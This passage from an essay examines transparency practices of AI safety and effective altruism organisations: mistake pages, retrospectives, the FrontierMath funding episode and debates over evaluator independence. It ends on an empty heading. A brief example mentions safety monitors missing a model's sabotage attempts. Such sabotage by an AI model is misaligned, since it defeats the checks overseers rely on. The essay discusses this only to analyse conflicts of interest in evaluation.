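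Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies that could profit from them. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety, and he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies. Part of this evidence is available only because MIRI put a 62-page record of the 2013 conversation online. Nobody could have known then that the record would help answer an accusation about Anthropic, which didn't exist yet.

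The record of what Amodei believed in 2013 is a convincing answer to the claim that the warnings are insincere. It is much less convincing about regulatory capture, because people who sincerely fear AI can still write rules that suit their own company, perhaps without noticing. It doesn't answer Gomez, who accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

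Lehane's phrase "several weeks" suggests that the talks began around August. The three companies could have announced then that they were discussing Hassabis's proposal, named the people attending, and promised to discuss tests and incident reports but never prices or release dates. They could also have posted a summary after each meeting and invited comments from Cohere, Meta and developers of open models.

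If the companies had published the drafts, critics could not have said the talks were happening "quietly", and the companies would have lost little, since Hassabis had already published the idea. Gomez might also have been able to object to a specific rule instead of to a cartel. But if the drafts had favoured large companies, publishing them would rightly have confirmed the critics' suspicion. Trump would probably not have changed his mind, because he was dismissing the danger itself.

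An announcement wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit, since the plaintiffs relied on public statements. It might even have prompted them to sue sooner, and any careless sentence in a meeting summary could have become evidence. But a published rule against discussing release dates, and summaries consistent with it, would have given the companies something to show a judge. Following the rule would also have made any agreement on pace harder to reach, and people who think a slowdown is urgent may not think the rule is worth that.

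The companies can still publish their draft standards and membership rules before the launch, early enough for Cohere and developers of open models to object to them.

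## Mistake pages and retrospectives

Mistake pages and retrospectives come after something has gone wrong, unlike published drafts, which let outsiders object beforehand. Several organisations copied the mistake page from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes to donors. GiveWell began posting its errors in 2007, and by November 2025 its list had 43 entries.

### How GiveWell's page works

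GiveWell divides the entries on its mistakes page into 11 major issues and 32 smaller ones. For each, it gives the dates, explains how it fell short and describes what it changed. It includes preventable errors that may have affected its decisions, particularly any that might make a donor reconsider, and leaves out missteps that mainly slowed its own work or growth. Readers can open four earlier versions of the page, the oldest from 2015, to check whether GiveWell has removed an awkward entry.

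Some entries on GiveWell's mistakes page are very awkward. In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld promoted GiveWell in comments on other people's blogs without saying that they worked there, and sometimes deliberately hid who they were. The board penalised them, announced the penalties and published a recording of its meeting. In 2013 Karnofsky was sharing a house with a colleague who was an old friend of the president of GiveDirectly, a charity that GiveWell recommended. The president had stayed at the house several times. GiveWell believes this did not affect its rankings but thinks it should have disclosed the connection. That admission is a useful precedent for AI safety, where many colleagues are also friends or housemates.

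A smaller entry shows the format working well. In April 2022 someone other than the donor emailed GiveWell to ask for a refund of a cryptocurrency donation. GiveWell had a rule against refunds, but the staff who handled the request thought it was straightforward and made an exception. GiveWell credited the donor with the gift and covered the $4,600 loss from its unrestricted funds.

GiveWell then explained why its staff had fallen for the trick. They were fairly new. Former colleagues had encountered the same scam, in which a stranger copies the public details of a transaction and claims to have sent too much, but nobody had added it to the training materials. GiveWell had also made exceptions to the refund rule before, without properly recording why. By September it had trained the team, put a clear warning on its donation pages and sent staff a memo about the rule. Any charity that accepts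 cryptocurrency could use this entry, but it has no follow-up, so readers don't know whether the new training has stopped a similar request.

GiveWell has posted follow-ups to its 2018 entry about unpublished research. In that entry, it admitted that it had kept most of its reviews of possible programmes private since 2016, because staff preferred investigating new opportunities to preparing old work for publication. It planned to make progress in 2020, but posted no update that year. In 2023 it reported that it was publishing its grant write-ups faster. In November 2025 it reported publishing 50 write-ups in eight months, more than in all of 2024, but 22 others were still unpublished more than three months after it had approved the grants, including eight that had waited over six months. Donors can see that GiveWell is improving but is still missing its own target seven years after it posted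 the entry.

### What makes an entry useful

An entry should help people at other organisations avoid the same mistake. For that, they need to know what went wrong, what the consequences were, why it happened, what the organisation changed and, from a later check, whether the change worked. The entries below include two from organisations that took up GiveWell's idea: the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and the EA Forum, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

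| Error | Cost | Cause | Change | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell refunded a scammer | $4,600 | New staff hadn't learned about the scam | Training and clearer rules | None |
| GiveWell left research unpublished | Outsiders couldn't examine the work | Staff put new investigations first | Deadlines, with team leaders responsible for them | 2023 and 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage | About 40% fewer sign-ups for eight months | An overstretched employee was too confident and didn't check the data | It restored the sign-up and decided to invest more in marketing | None |
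| CEA left a conference inbox unread | Some people waited up to 36 days for an answer | One person was responsible and didn't check it | Several people now monitor it | None |

The effect of a mistake is often the hardest part to state. A reader of an early version of CEA's page complained that an entry about being too slow to send money to student and local groups gave no date or sense of scale. GiveWell's entry on mosquito nets is more useful to donors because it estimates the effect. GiveWell had assumed that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get a net from somewhere other than the campaigns it was assessing. Newer evidence suggested that the figure for young children might be 25 to 50%, which could lower GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness by 15 to 30%.

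GiveWell has also started checking old grants, usually two to three years after making them. Twelve days after publishing *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, GiveWell discovered that it had misestimated the impact of one grant. It reviewed both grants it had looked back on, corrected the page and put the dates at the top.

### CEA, 80,000 Hours and others

Unlike GiveWell's page, CEA's *Mistakes we've made* has a section on the underlying problems that CEA blames for many separate errors. These include running too many projects with about 20 staff, and having five leaders between 2016 and 2019 with too little guidance from the board. The section is useful because readers might otherwise think that an unread inbox, a cancelled website and a late grant were unrelated.

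CEA also warns that current staff may not know about mistakes from its early years, and advises readers to look at its work instead of just taking its word. It links to a long outside criticism from September 2022, whose author found that the page covered many of the problems but far from all of them.

Several of CEA's entries are about broken promises to publish something. It promised a "detailed review" of the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 programme whose interviews had made some applicants deeply uncomfortable. The staff involved had already left when CEA made this promise. It never published the review, and now thinks too much time has passed for one to be worthwhile. CEA had also repeatedly missed its announced dates for opening grant rounds. It then stopped sharing timelines and budgets by default until it was reasonably confident of keeping to them. This was sensible, but it means that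 admitting missed deadlines led CEA to announce fewer deadlines.

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* is more relevant to AI safety, which the organisation considers probably the most pressing problem in the world. One entry describes how 80,000 Hours overstated its impact when it counted people who had changed careers because of its advice. It discovered this only after Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, contacted people in some of the most important cases and asked what they would have done without the advice. Some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had given itself, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact on these careers by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

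Another entry shows how to disclose a mistake that involves dangerous information. Some time before 2019, an adviser at 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of certain biology research. The person they were advising published the research to advance their career, and later regretted publishing because the work might contribute to dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours says what kind of advice was wrong and what it led to, without identifying the research. An AI safety organisation could describe a similar mistake in the same way.

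Giving What We Can also has a mistake page, *Our mistakes*, and gives almost the same reasons for it as CEA, its former parent organisation. Sentience Institute credits GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators with the idea, and says it has omitted a few mistakes to protect people's privacy. Giving Green's *Our Mistakes* (2022) also credits other effective altruism organisations. AI safety shares many funders and staff with effective altruism, so an AI safety organisation without a mistake page has probably heard of the practice.

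### Lightcone's doubts about the field

Organisations mostly don't question their purpose on their mistake pages, but in a retrospective they can ask whether a project should have existed at all, as Lightcone did in its account of closing its shared offices.

Lightcone opened offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI safety and related causes, and closed them in March 2023. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which mostly consists of messages they had already sent to the people who worked there. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000, or roughly $1.3 million a year before staff time. They thought the rent was about one and a half times what was necessary, because they had started in a flexible shared building and then put off signing a longer lease. They estimated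 that 500 to 600 people had used the offices.

Habryka's loss of confidence in AI safety and effective altruism was a bigger reason for closing than money. He had believed that both were roughly on track, so that helping them grow would be good for the world. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Habryka thought the deception at FTX was extreme in scale but similar in kind to what he saw elsewhere in the movement.

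Habryka had expressed some of his doubts earlier, in a message from October 2022. He wrote that people worried about AI had produced a substantial part of the progress towards it, and that many safety researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable. Influential people had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts, including some that accused OpenAI of not taking safety seriously, without posting any counterargument. He had also given in to pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. He added that he might be rationalising, since he disliked how professional his social circle had become.

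Pace's criticism was more practical. He had increasingly admitted people because they had a good reputation or a large funder rather than because Lightcone's team respected their work. Few new projects had come out of people meeting there, except between people who already knew each other well.

The October message became public after about five months, and the explanations from January 2023 after less than two. Habryka and Pace didn't mention any legal obstacle. They were limited by time, and copying the messages was easier than writing a full retrospective, which they said they might do later. They also left out the names of most of the individuals they criticised.

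Organisations that write about a failure often make it seem that they had a respectable reason for every decision. Habryka and Pace mostly avoided this by publishing what they had told people at the time, but this also meant that they offered little evidence for some very broad accusations. Before the closure, Pace had interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other people who used them. He learned of several benefits and came away more hopeful, but he didn't say what the benefits were. Someone considering opening a similar office would want that list at least as much as Habryka's opinion of the field.

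Publishing the messages did let a reader check Lightcone's later decisions against them. By early 2025, Lightcone was giving priority to Lighthaven, a venue it runs in Berkeley. A reader asked how this differed from the offices that Lightcone had feared were harmful. A team member replied that Lighthaven mostly hosts events and has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas over 100 people had more or less permanent access to the offices. The team member also said that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes people less likely to flatter their hosts. A colleague added that Lightcone still believed in shared spaces but had come to regret which community it invested in. This lesson is more useful than anything in the 2023 post, and Lightcone might never have written it down if readers had been unable to refer to that post.

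### MIRI's failed research

MIRI admitted in December 2020 that its secret research had largely failed, and repeated this in its January 2024 strategy update. By the end of that year it was blunter, writing that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024).

The strategy update also describes an early mistake and an internal disagreement. Malo recalls that Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI changed direction around 2003. Malo also included a note from someone at MIRI who disagreed with the new strategy, which few readers would otherwise have known. This person thought that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term,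 and that MIRI should develop safety standards and technical arguments for regulators instead of relying on philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

MIRI shifted its strategy during 2023 but didn't announce the change until January 2024. Its regular newsletter had stopped in July 2022 and didn't return for 21 months, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). A donor who relied on the newsletter would have heard nothing during 2023.

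MIRI described the failure and the change, but said much less about the cause, which makes its account less useful as a mistake page. It said it now prefers policy work partly because recent AI models had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, but it kept the technical ideas that went wrong secret. MIRI also presented its own lack of progress alongside the whole field's. That is probably accurate, but it makes MIRI's own mistakes easier to overlook.

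The announcement did MIRI little visible harm. Most replies on the EA Forum praised it, several for its humility. One reader feared that the change would put people off technical research without achieving much in politics. Another accused MIRI of having misled people earlier, and later apologised for the tone. The admission was also much easier for MIRI than it would be for an organisation with three months of money left. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and told donors that it didn't urgently need more.

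### The Effective Ventures investigation

Effective Ventures (EV) was less able to speak freely. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that provided a legal home for about a dozen projects. In November 2022 these included CEA, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. In December 2023, *EV updates* announced that EV had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

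Shortly after the collapse, EV asked the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, told the EA Forum that the team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the alleged fraud. Three executives who had pleaded guilty supported this at Bankman-Fried's trial, testifying that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

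EV published the finding 13 months after the collapse, but not the full results. It explained that more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and hadn't agreed to publication, and could waive legal privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers out of court. A client that publishes some of these communications may lose the right to withhold others. These were serious reasons, particularly while the bankruptcy estate could still demand money.

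The published finding is narrow, because someone at EV could have ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, or failed to ask where a donation came from, without knowing of any fraud. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from one of EV's boards in 2023, wrote that the investigation was mainly about EV's legal exposure. She wanted an outside investigation, with public results, into the mistakes that people in effective altruism had made in their dealings with FTX. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* repeated her call in July 2024. Kagan wasn't neutral, because she had left after serious disagreements with the board, but she had seen more than most of the people asking for an investigation.

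Zach Robinson, who had become chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023, published a fuller account, *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, in October 2024, almost two years after the collapse. He wrote it in a personal capacity. Before the collapse, neither charity had a chief executive, so the boards made executive decisions. In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had just started and covered every project operating in Britain. The American charity had no full-time equivalent. The boards had begun to discuss reforms but carried out few before the crisis.

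Robinson then listed what had changed. EV hired executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and started running background checks on large donors. Every member of both boards left, for various reasons. EV eventually decided to close and turn its projects into independent organisations. Someone setting up a shared legal home for AI safety projects could learn a lot from this without knowing who at EV had said what about Bankman-Fried.

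Robinson left out sensitive information about staff and material restricted by law or a promise of confidentiality. He also left out the wider lessons for effective altruism, because the post had already taken an immense amount of time. He described an earlier EV policy, adopted on strong legal advice, that restricted what staff and board members could say to outsiders. EV loosened it over time. Robinson accepted that silence from people with inside knowledge had probably made others feel ignored, or suspect that someone was deliberately hiding information.

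The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was able to publish more in the report on its own inquiry. According to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse*, EV's trustees had set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and told Britain's National Crime Agency that the money might have come from crime. This is reassuring about the trustees' conduct once the crisis began, but it has little bearing on Kagan's question, which was also about why so many people had trusted Bankman-Fried beforehand.

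EV might have avoided part of the problem by commissioning two reviews, a private one run by lawyers and a public one written by a separate reviewer. The second reviewer would have told each witness before the interview how the report would use their words. EV's lawyers would probably have objected to the public review while a claim for $26.8 million was open, because a witness's public account could be used against EV in court. They would have had less reason to object after the settlement, but EV would have had to pay for many of the interviews twice.

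### What it costs to publish a failure

People who live near an organisation's staff, or go to the same parties, often hear about its mistakes. A mistake page gives the same information to a student in another country who is deciding where to apply, and gives insiders something more reliable than gossip. It also invites corrections, sometimes from unexpected sources. In 2018 GiveWell counted one funding need twice and recommended $100,000 too much for a deworming charity's programme, and it learned of the error from the programme itself.

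The most common drawback of publishing mistakes is the staff time it takes. One person running a small organisation said that naming its main funder on its website wasn't among their thirty most important tasks. Someone replied that doing so would take less time than writing the comment. That is true of one line about a funder, but a good mistake entry takes longer because somebody has to establish what happened, ask the people involved and agree on wording that treats them fairly. An error of 10% in last year's accounts is probably worth this effort, but an error of 1% isn't.

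Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an honest statement. To be open with donors, GiveWell told them in November 2021 that it expected to carry over about $110 million because it was raising money faster than it could find good ways to spend it. It had made a conceptual error, and it actually carried over $18 million that was ready to grant and about $40 million that wasn't yet available. Some people continued to believe that GiveWell had more money than it could spend. GiveWell thinks this reduced donations, and that better forecasting would have led to more lives saved or improved.

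Publishing more gives an organisation more chances to publish something it shouldn't. In 2012 GiveWell discovered that it had posted two sets of interview notes before the interviewees had approved them. That October it also posted a draft that discussed particular people and organisations. It replaced the draft within five minutes, but a copy stayed in Google's cache for several hours. An AI safety organisation that published unapproved notes on a company's unreleased model could lose its access to the company.

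Another complaint is that open organisations attract more criticism than closed ones. Suppose two evaluators each make ten significant errors in a year, and outsiders discover two at each. One evaluator publishes all ten. A researcher who compares the two by counting known errors finds ten at the open evaluator and two at the closed one, although their work is equally reliable. The researcher could correct for this if they knew that outsiders usually catch a fifth of all errors, but hardly anyone knows that figure.

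The reasoning behind the complaint is convincing, but most of the evidence for it is personal experience. Robinson wrote that the EA Forum magnifies criticism of people in visible jobs, which can discourage candidates, and that confidentiality often stops those criticised from answering. He also found people overwhelmingly kind in private. MIRI received more praise than blame for its admission. An organisation may even gain from describing a mistake it has already fixed, and hiding a mistake risks worse publicity if somebody else finds it. The first few organisations to publish face the greatest danger, and if readers treat them harshly, others will keep quiet.

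Whether publishing mistakes is worthwhile depends on what an organisation is for. GiveWell exists to give the public trustworthy advice, so showing where that advice went wrong is part of its job. An evaluator such as METR is in a similar position, because people rely on its judgment of how dangerous a model is. The case is weaker for a four-person research group that publishes its code and data, since other researchers can find most of its errors by reading the work.

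### Proposed remedies

One proposed remedy is for prominent people to talk about their own failures. *Some ideas for improving or reducing the costs of failure transparency* describes this as especially valuable because such people have relatively less status to lose. Lightcone and MIRI were both well known before they published, and a new group that was equally frank might be judged less generously.

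The same post lists questions for deciding whether a failure is worth sharing, such as how far it would apply to other projects and whether the team would do the project again. The most useful question is whether a colleague, a funder and the people the project was meant to help would agree with the team's evaluation. 80,000 Hours could have asked this before publishing its impact figures, and Cotra found the answer through calls.

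Another suggestion is to collect anonymous reports of mistakes. In a field this small, removing a name often wouldn't hide who was involved. "A fellowship in London lost its applicants' files last spring" might describe only one programme. An organisation also can't easily answer an anonymous accusation, and readers can't check it. A trusted collector could instead wait for several similar reports and publish what they have in common, for example that four programmes had lost data because a departing employee held the only password. That would protect people better but delay publication.

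For larger failures, the post proposes committees that would interview the people involved, read the documents and write a neutral report. This is close to what Kagan wanted for FTX. It would help stop organisations from being their own judges, but a committee couldn't make anyone talk. In such a small field, it would also be hard to find members who know the subject and have no friends on either side.

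### How widely organisations do this

Having a mistake page is different from keeping it up. The dates on these pages and retrospectives vary a lot.

| Organisation | Document | Most recent date |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Mistake page | Updated November 2025 |
| Giving Green | Mistake page | Updated July 2025 |
| CEA | Mistake page | Updated January 2024, and still showing that date in March 2026 |
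| 80,000 Hours | Mistake page | Newest section covers 2021 and 2022 |
| Sentience Institute | Mistake page | Newest section covers 2022 |
| MIRI | Account of its failed research and new strategy | December 2024 |
| Effective Ventures | Retrospective on its reforms | October 2024 |
| Lightcone | Retrospective on its offices | March 2023, with later replies to readers |

The two pages with dates in 2025 belong to organisations that advise donors on global health and climate change. CEA and 80,000 Hours have probably made more mistakes since their latest entries. Perhaps they now write about them elsewhere, or perhaps nobody took over the pages when staff changed. A page that depends on one conscientious employee is likely to stop being updated when that person leaves, so it helps to make updates part of somebody's job description.

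MIRI and Lightcone are the only AI safety organisations in the table. At METR, Cotra's 2026 essay on the Frontier Risk Report is partly a retrospective, since it describes how the companies' restrictions hampered the project. But it is one participant's account, and it mainly argues for more transparency from AI companies.

These examples aren't enough to calculate an adoption rate for AI safety organisations. That would require checking Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the training programme MATS in the same way, and looking for newer documents from METR, MIRI and Lightcone. An annual report that only lists papers and new staff shouldn't count, but a dated correction beneath an evaluation should if it explains the error and what the evaluator changed, even if it isn't titled "mistakes".

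## Who pays the evaluators

Anyone who relies on a test of an AI model needs to know who paid for it and who had already seen the questions. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models). Mathematicians wrote new problems for it so that no model could have been trained on them, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and had access to the solutions, but the public did not know this when Epoch announced it.

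### Why nobody knew about OpenAI

Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored below 2% on FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored slightly over 25%. The same day Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems for FrontierMath without knowing that OpenAI was funding it. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had all the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test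 any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Google, for example, could learn its model's score but could not study the problems the model got wrong unless OpenAI agreed.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for o3, so readers didn't learn of OpenAI's role until then. Epoch admitted that many contributors hadn't known an AI company was paying. The contract doesn't fully explain this, because it had never stopped Epoch from telling them.

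The reason may have been ordinary disorganisation, if the people who recruited mathematicians hadn't negotiated the contract. Contributors still lost the chance to refuse to help OpenAI measure and improve its models, or to ask for more money than they would expect from a nonprofit, as some might have done. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with contributors a condition of any agreement.

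### What o3's score meant

OpenAI's access made o3's 25% score harder to interpret, because OpenAI could have trained o3 on the solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this, and an OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

A company can also gain from a benchmark without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company has 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 20% on problems of this difficulty. On a test of 300 problems, luck would typically move a score by about two points. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 20 would score about 24% on average. A company that announced only that score would make its model look better than it was.

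Epoch's safeguard was the set of 50 problems with withheld solutions. Besiroglu's first comment gave the impression that this set already existed, but EA Forum user bruce pointed out that it didn't. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called Epoch's messages "muddled" and objected that OpenAI would still own and see the 50 questions. He had a point, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions does prevent simple copying, though, and a company that paid for its own solutions would find it hard to call the result an accident.

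In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or an older set of 180 problems instead of the 290 in Epoch's test. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the gap as a reason to examine benchmark results more closely.

The older set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the older 180, o3 would have solved only 16% of those. The rest of the gap could still have innocent causes, such as computing power or changes to the model before release. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, closely matched its measurements.

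There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. But if Epoch had disclosed the arrangement in November, readers could have treated the December score as a company's result on a test it owned, and waited for an independent run.

### Epoch's disclosures since then

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make both public. Its *Funders* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists contracts with Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI appears three times, for the original FrontierMath benchmark, an audit of its data, and software for a newer benchmark.

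Epoch doesn't disclose the amounts of its contracts with companies, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI provides 2% of its income or 30%. Epoch does disclose that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, and argues that the gains would increase its capacity when its work matters most. That may be sensible financial planning, but it means an organisation that measures AI progress for the public also profits if investors become more excited about AI.

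Epoch changed its arrangements as well as its disclosures. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. Nobody has solved these problems, so there were no solutions for a company to see in advance. Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed answers, and anyone can buy access to these programs. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer, and it can check as many attempts as it likes in private. Competitors that haven't paid can't do this, but they know about OpenAI's access and can buy the same access themselves.

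Keeping a benchmark private also makes its errors harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch fixed or removed 147 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems (42%) in June 2026. The same page carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark. This is much better than an acknowledgement in a paper, because even readers who only want to look up a score will see it.

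### The Evaluator Forum's letter

FrontierMath only measures what models can do. Evaluators who work inside an AI company may have to judge whether its models are safe to use, and the company has more to lose from an unwelcome safety judgment than from a low FrontierMath score.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out terms for embedded evaluators' work. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and more than 200 people eventually signed the letter. The signatories wanted every leading AI company to embed several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Evaluators would publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and companies could redact only certain kinds of sensitive information, for a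 limited time. They also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

Their condition on independence has three minimum requirements. An AI company shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, the two shouldn't have other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. An evaluator that a company pays $500,000 a year, whatever the result, could meet all three and still have a reason to be gentle if it wanted the contract renewed. The condition on continued funding would help only if the money came from a source the company didn't control.

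### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that most of the Forum's twelve members weren't independent in any sense the public should accept. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organisation. He asked how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors.

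Two of Bak-Coleman's examples are people. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR and Guidelight disclose these roles on their own websites, where Bak-Coleman found them. He also published a large diagram of the connections, made with a lot of help from AI, and asked readers to report errors.

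METR's account of its funding confirms part of the criticism, that evaluators share funders. Its donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and funds that Longview manages, and the first two also give to Epoch. METR has also hired staff from AI companies and grantmakers.

Other facts fit his account less well. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its first large funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative based at TED, and its donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which support many causes besides AI. However, METR doesn't disclose how much each donor gave. Readers can't tell whether Pew provided 1% of the budget or a third, so they can't judge how much METR depends on a small circle of AI safety donors.

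METR's rule against company money also leaves an indirect route open. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic but doesn't work there can give to a charity that supports METR. How much this matters depends on whether the donor can influence METR's work and how much METR relies on the money. Bak-Coleman's diagram shows that such connections exist, but not that a donor has ever changed a finding.

The letter's signatories include people from well outside this circle, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Their support is a reason to take the conditions seriously, but it doesn't make the organisations that would do the work any more independent.

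### The reply

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the Forum had published in December 2025. It includes a checklist of possible conflicts for evaluators to complete. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models respond to mental health problems.

On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's 19 pages leave out basic rules that other fields settled long ago. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can answer no.

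Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the move doesn't appear in the report's checklist. For METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was no, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people and contributed to the published safety information for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model.

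The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under that rule, someone who left OpenAI in September 2025 would have to disclose that job in papers about OpenAI until September 2029. The Forum could add a similar rule to its checklist in one sentence, and this is probably Bak-Coleman's most useful suggestion.

METR has a reasonable explanation for hiring people who have worked at AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at those companies. An evaluator that hired nobody with this experience would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might not notice when a company's explanation made no sense. A former OpenAI employee could explain the company's systems to the team while someone else decides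 how the report describes their weaknesses.

### Disclosure and independence

The case of the evaluator in job talks also shows how little disclosure can achieve by itself. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, as radical transparency requires, and that disclosure was Bak-Coleman's source. But the evaluator still had a personal reason to avoid annoying Anthropic.

Readers can't easily correct for a disclosed conflict of interest. Suppose a report estimates that a company's monitors miss 10% of a model's sabotage attempts, and discloses that one of its writers hopes to work for the company. A careful reader will suspect that the true figure is higher, but can't tell from the disclosure whether an evaluator with no such hopes would have written 11% or 30%, or whether the writer was fair and 10% is right.

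| Tie | When or where outsiders could learn of it | What disclosure didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI owned FrontierMath's problems | January 2025, after o3's score | OpenAI could still see most of the solutions |
| A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic | In METR's assessment | The evaluator had a reason to please Anthropic |
| Cunningham had worked at OpenAI | On Cunningham's website, but not in the report's checklist | Cunningham may have friends or old loyalties there |
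| Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI | In company announcements | An investor could gain from a harsh report on its rival |
| AI companies give METR free use of their models | On METR's website | A company could withdraw it |

Goodfire's case is less clear than the others. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But the standard prohibits financial control only by the company under evaluation, so a controlling stake held by one of that company's competitors wouldn't automatically disqualify Goodfire.

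A United Nations panel on AI faced similar criticism in September 2026. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation. As with FrontierMath, outsiders raised the problem before the institution explained it, which makes people wonder what else they haven't been told. But the admission doesn't show that the panel's conclusions were wrong, just as METR's disclosure didn't make its assessment right.

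### Reducing the dependence

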